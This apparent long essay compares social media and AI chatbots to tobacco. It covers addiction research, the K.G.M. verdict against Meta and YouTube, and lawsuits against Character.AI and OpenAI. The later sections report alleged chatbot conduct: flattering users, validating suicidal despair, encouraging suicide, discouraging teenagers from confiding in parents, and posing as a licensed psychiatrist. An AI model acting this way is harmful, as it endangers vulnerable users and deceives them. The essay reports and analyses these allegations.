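There is some sign of withdrawal when people stop using social media. Researchers reanalysed experiments that Ferguson had collected and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer breaks made them feel better. Haidt and Rausch compare the early dip to withdrawal, but people may also feel worse because they miss their friends.

Most of the people Allcott and colleagues paid to stay off the platform did so. On a typical day, only 15% to 20% of them used it, versus 90% of the comparison group. But they had volunteered, so the most compulsive users may never have signed up. In another set of studies, most young adults asked to limit their use to 30 minutes a day did not do so, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. This is poor evidence of addiction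 because, unlike a smoker who wants to quit and cannot, they had no particular wish to cut down.

People may also stay on a platform they dislike for reasons other than addiction. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students on average wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to give it up if most others on campus did too.

The designs of the two products are easier to compare. After Judge Kessler's ruling, the tobacco companies had to state publicly that they had designed cigarettes to be more addictive, for example by choosing filters and paper so that smokers took in more nicotine. Social media companies use endless scrolling, notifications and public counts of likes to keep people on the platform. Haidt and Rausch quote a senior data scientist at Meta who compared the unpredictable rewards of these features to those of slot machines and feared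 making the product "more addictive". Most of the internal messages they quote became public through lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers chose what to cite.

Television producers and novelists also want to hold people's attention, and that does not prove that they cause addiction. A company could test a feature by switching it off for a random group of users and seeing whether they regained control over their use. The National Academies proposed such an experiment with automatic scrolling.

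### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

A Los Angeles jury considered the claim of addiction in early 2026 in a bellwether trial for a large group of California cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

She avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users and had failed to warn them of the risk. But the companies can still argue that any harm came from the content, because a feed without content would hook nobody. The verdict does not settle that argument for other courts.

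On 25 March the jury found that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. Ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America. The jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports an award of $6 million, made up of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. "We wanted them to feel it," one juror said, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, equalled about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue.

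MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta and Google had both appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The jurors had to decide whether the companies had probably contributed to one woman's injuries, not how many other people the platforms had harmed. K.G.M. was not a typical user, since people who come to no harm do not sue, and a small average effect does not show that the jury was wrong about her. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may be true of the national rise in depression but false of K.G.M.

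### Benefits, free speech and warning labels

A teenager who leaves social media may give up more than a smoker who quits. The National Academies noted that gay and transgender teenagers, and those who are seriously ill or bereaved, may find support online that they lack elsewhere. In a survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch answer that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too, and that young people have other ways to keep in touch. Their reply is more convincing for teenagers with friends at school than for those whose only support is online. The benefits weigh more heavily against bans than against safer design, which could keep most of them.

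Social media also carries speech, which the US Constitution protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that this protection can cover a platform's choices about which posts to show, but it did not decide whether the protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Critics of this objection reply that a limit on night-time notifications censors nobody's opinion. The quality of the research can also affect whether courts uphold a law. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies behind it showed correlation, not causation.

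Warning labels don't change the product or its benefits, but they force a company to display the government's message. In June 2024 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, asked Congress to require a label stating that social media "is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents". Minnesota and California passed label laws the following year.

American courts allow the government more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial warnings, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", than to require opinions. Murthy's wording is defensible because studies do find an association between social media and harm, but many readers would take it to mean that social media causes the harm, which researchers still dispute. A more accurate label would persuade few teenagers to use their phones less, because it would say that teenagers who spend over five hours a day on social media are more often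 depressed, and that nobody knows how much of this social media causes.

K.G.M. won partly on a claim of failure to warn, so a warning label could even help social media companies in court, as the label on cigarette packs helped tobacco companies.

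## The same comparison applied to AI chatbots

In January 2026, eight years after he compared Facebook with cigarettes, Benioff made a similar argument about AI at Davos. "Bad things were happening all over the world because social media was fully unregulated," he said, and he saw the same thing happening with AI (Quartz, 2026). He said AI models had become "suicide coaches" in the past year. *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he called for changes to Section 230 so that technology companies would have to answer for the damage they do to families.

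Salesforce now sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for businesses, so Benioff has more at stake than he did in 2018. Strict rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or role play, would still cost him little, but a law that made companies liable for everything their AI writes could cost him a lot.

### The cases against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or real people. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021, after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built there, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

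In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and she alleged that it had encouraged him to take his own life. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) said the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, gain children's trust and replace the real relationships in their lives.

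Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

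In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. Pennsylvania sued later, alleging that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist with invented credentials. The tobacco comparison has little relevance to Pennsylvania's complaint, which alleges the unlawful practice of medicine and doesn't depend on anyone becoming addicted.

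Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Forty attorneys general warned the court that its limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states also objected to the sale of private chats. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

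On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to the technology. No under-18 accounts or data will go to the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still had to approve both deals, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

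The two bids come to about 2% of the $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. The states' tobacco settlement worked because cigarette makers stayed profitable enough to pay for decades. People with claims against a bankrupt start-up have to share what is left with its other creditors.

### The cases against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the chatbot became Adam's "closest confidant", validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family (Clay Calvert, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first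 (Fortune, 2025). According to the complaint, OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its court answer, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Both sides may be describing the same transcript accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and validate a user's despair in another.

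Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that helped bring many of these cases, announced more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

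In April, a federal judge let a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself proceed alongside the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). These rulings are all procedural and don't decide whether ChatGPT caused a death.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the complaint alleges that the company released ChatGPT knowing that it harmed users, and that it marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expected other plaintiffs to model their suits on Florida's.

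On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, using the same outside lawyers and complaints that share long passages of text. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, poor tax advice, and computer crimes committed by AI agents. Meta had settled the same kind of consumer protection claims two months earlier, but only a small part of the claims against OpenAI concerns dependence on the product.

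OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

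### How the design is supposed to cause harm

The plaintiffs' theory starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Companies train chatbots partly on how people rate the answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update made the chatbot too flattering. The company admitted it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval.

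Chatbots also imitate emotion. Character.AI marketed its characters as "AI that feels alive", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action*. Many chatbots can also recall what a user told them weeks before, so the user feels known. Agreement, warmth and memory together are said to build trust, which leads users to confide more.

On this account, the user then comes to depend on the chatbot because it is available at any hour and rarely objects, and begins to consult it instead of friends or parents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. In a crisis, the user has few people to turn to, and a chatbot that tends to agree may agree that the situation is hopeless or that a delusion is true. Long conversations add to the danger. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could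 become less reliable as a conversation went on.

There is some evidence for each of these steps, but much less that one leads to the next. Someone who is already suicidal and isolated may turn to a chatbot for that reason, in which case the crisis would explain the dependence. The flattery may also be an unintended side effect of training. That would weaken a claim of deliberate manipulation, but not necessarily a claim of defective design, which concerns the product rather than its maker's motives.

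### Are chatbots addictive and harmful?

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week study of 981 adults, which Fang, Liu and colleagues published in 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people.

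Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Critics cite this result, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

The randomized part of the experiment gives the design theory little support. At first, people who talked to a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded among heavy users. If sounding human were enough to create dependence, the voice groups should have been more dependent. But the participants were adults who used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and they were not talking to characters built for romance or role play.

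The claim of addiction looks stronger against companion chatbots than against ChatGPT. Garcia told senators that, according to public reporting, users spent an average of more than two hours a day with Character.AI's characters. OpenAI's average is under 15 minutes, but a small group of teenagers could still be spending hours on ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

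When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing it would affect young users who had become dependent on it. Distress would be a sign of withdrawal, but it could also be grief for something the user experienced as a friend. A survey of those users before and after the change would have been more informative than anything in the complaints.

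The plaintiffs have a word-for-word record of what the chatbot wrote to the person who died, a kind of evidence of harm that smokers never had. This record can show that a chatbot responded dangerously, but not what would have happened without it. Finding that out would require comparing similarly distressed people who did and did not use chatbots. The study would also have to count people whom a chatbot persuaded to get help, who are unlikely to appear in lawsuits because they have no reason to sue.

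### What the companies knew and disclosed

The eight states accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety. They cite its nonprofit origins, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ it claimed for its app. They also argue that warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders should have alerted the company to the dangers. These allegations suggest that OpenAI broke promises and ignored warnings, but they include nothing comparable to Yeaman's memo, in which a tobacco company's own lawyer stated privately what the industry denied in public.

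Unlike cigarette makers in the 1950s, OpenAI has itself published some of the most damaging facts about its product. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also said that in a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT's previous model responded as the company wanted 77% of the time, compared with 91% for the new one.

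Any service with 800 million users will have many who are in despair, so the million users are not evidence that ChatGPT made people suicidal. OpenAI described such conversations as "extremely rare". Still, the figure shows that the company knew by then how many vulnerable people were relying on its safeguards.

The disclosure came two months after the Raines sued and six months after Adam died, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew when it released the version he used, or whether the company said less in public than its staff said in private. Only internal records could show that, and plaintiffs will seek them as the cases proceed.

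Google's decision not to release a chatbot built by Character.AI's future founders has played a similar part in the case against Character.AI. At an early stage of the case, Judge Conway inferred from this decision that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that she could not yet consider what either company had fixed since 2021. Because the case settled, Google never had to present that evidence.

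### Section 230 and free speech

Benioff said at Davos that if a language model coaches a child into suicide, technology companies are "not responsible because of Section 230". He is probably wrong about the law, which covers only information "provided by another information content provider". A provider is anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, and OpenAI's own model composes ChatGPT's answers. During oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content.

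The companies could reply that the output depends on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. Character.AI might have a stronger argument here, since its users design many of the characters. But nobody had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The Next Web says that courts have since rejected the defence, but names no ruling.

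Free speech is a more serious obstacle. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims for injury because they attacked expression. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage of the case. The free speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, told Bloomberg Law that chatbot output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate anyone's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, answered that users also have a right to receive information. She argued that if the output had no protection, a government could require chatbots to express only its own views on gender or marriage.

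Branum's point is persuasive, but protection for chatbot output need not be absolute. The law professor Mary Anne Franks noted that speech can be incitement or a threat, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A court could also distinguish what a chatbot says from how the company built the service. An order to check ages, or to alert a parent when a child is in danger, does not control which opinions a chatbot expresses. The states' consumer protection claims avoid much of the problem because they concern OpenAI's own statements about safety, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

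Plaintiffs who rely on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, must also show that a chatbot is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2025 that would apply product liability law to AI systems directly. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had opposed Benioff's call for regulation in 2018, signed a state law that requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit content for minors.

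### The critics' case, and how chatbots differ

Clay Calvert, who writes on free speech for AEI, has made the fullest case against the comparison. He first made it about social media, arguing that suing cigarette makers raised no First Amendment problem because cigarettes convey no expression. The newsletter The American Enterprise makes the same argument. Reason's *Social Media Is Not Tobacco* (2026) adds that the speech on social media differs for every user.

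Calvert also points out that many factors influence a suicide, so causation in the chatbot lawsuits has to be argued case by case. He adds that if chatbot output is protected speech, most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. A company that feared a jury verdict over any conversation might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which could drive away people who had nobody else to tell.

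His argument is weaker in one respect. A social media company can say it only passes on what other people wrote, but OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Its own test results show that it can measure how the model responds to a suicidal teenager before releasing it.

The harm in these lawsuits also develops faster than lung cancer or the gradual depression that critics attribute to Instagram. It is often an acute episode, such as a suicide or a delusion, that builds over weeks or months. Researchers could learn little about how often this happens from a small change in the average user's mood. They would need very large samples, or access to the companies' records of conversations that went wrong.

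ChatGPT is also a general-purpose product. The same chatbot that allegedly validated Adam Raine's despair helps other teenagers with homework. Public health officials wanted people to stop smoking, but few of ChatGPT's critics want people to stop using it for schoolwork. Haugen's seat belt analogy therefore fits ChatGPT better than the tobacco analogy does. A companion chatbot that sells romance to teenagers has a narrower purpose, so teenagers would lose less from an age limit on it.

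The lawsuits have also come unusually early. Facebook opened in 2004, and the states sued Meta in 2023. Garcia sued about two years after Character.AI opened to the public, and the Raines sued less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Early suits may force changes before many more people are harmed, but juries may have to decide before researchers have much evidence. Waiting would not entirely solve that problem, because companies replace their models every few months, and a ten-year study like those of smokers would end long after the chatbots it began with had been replaced.
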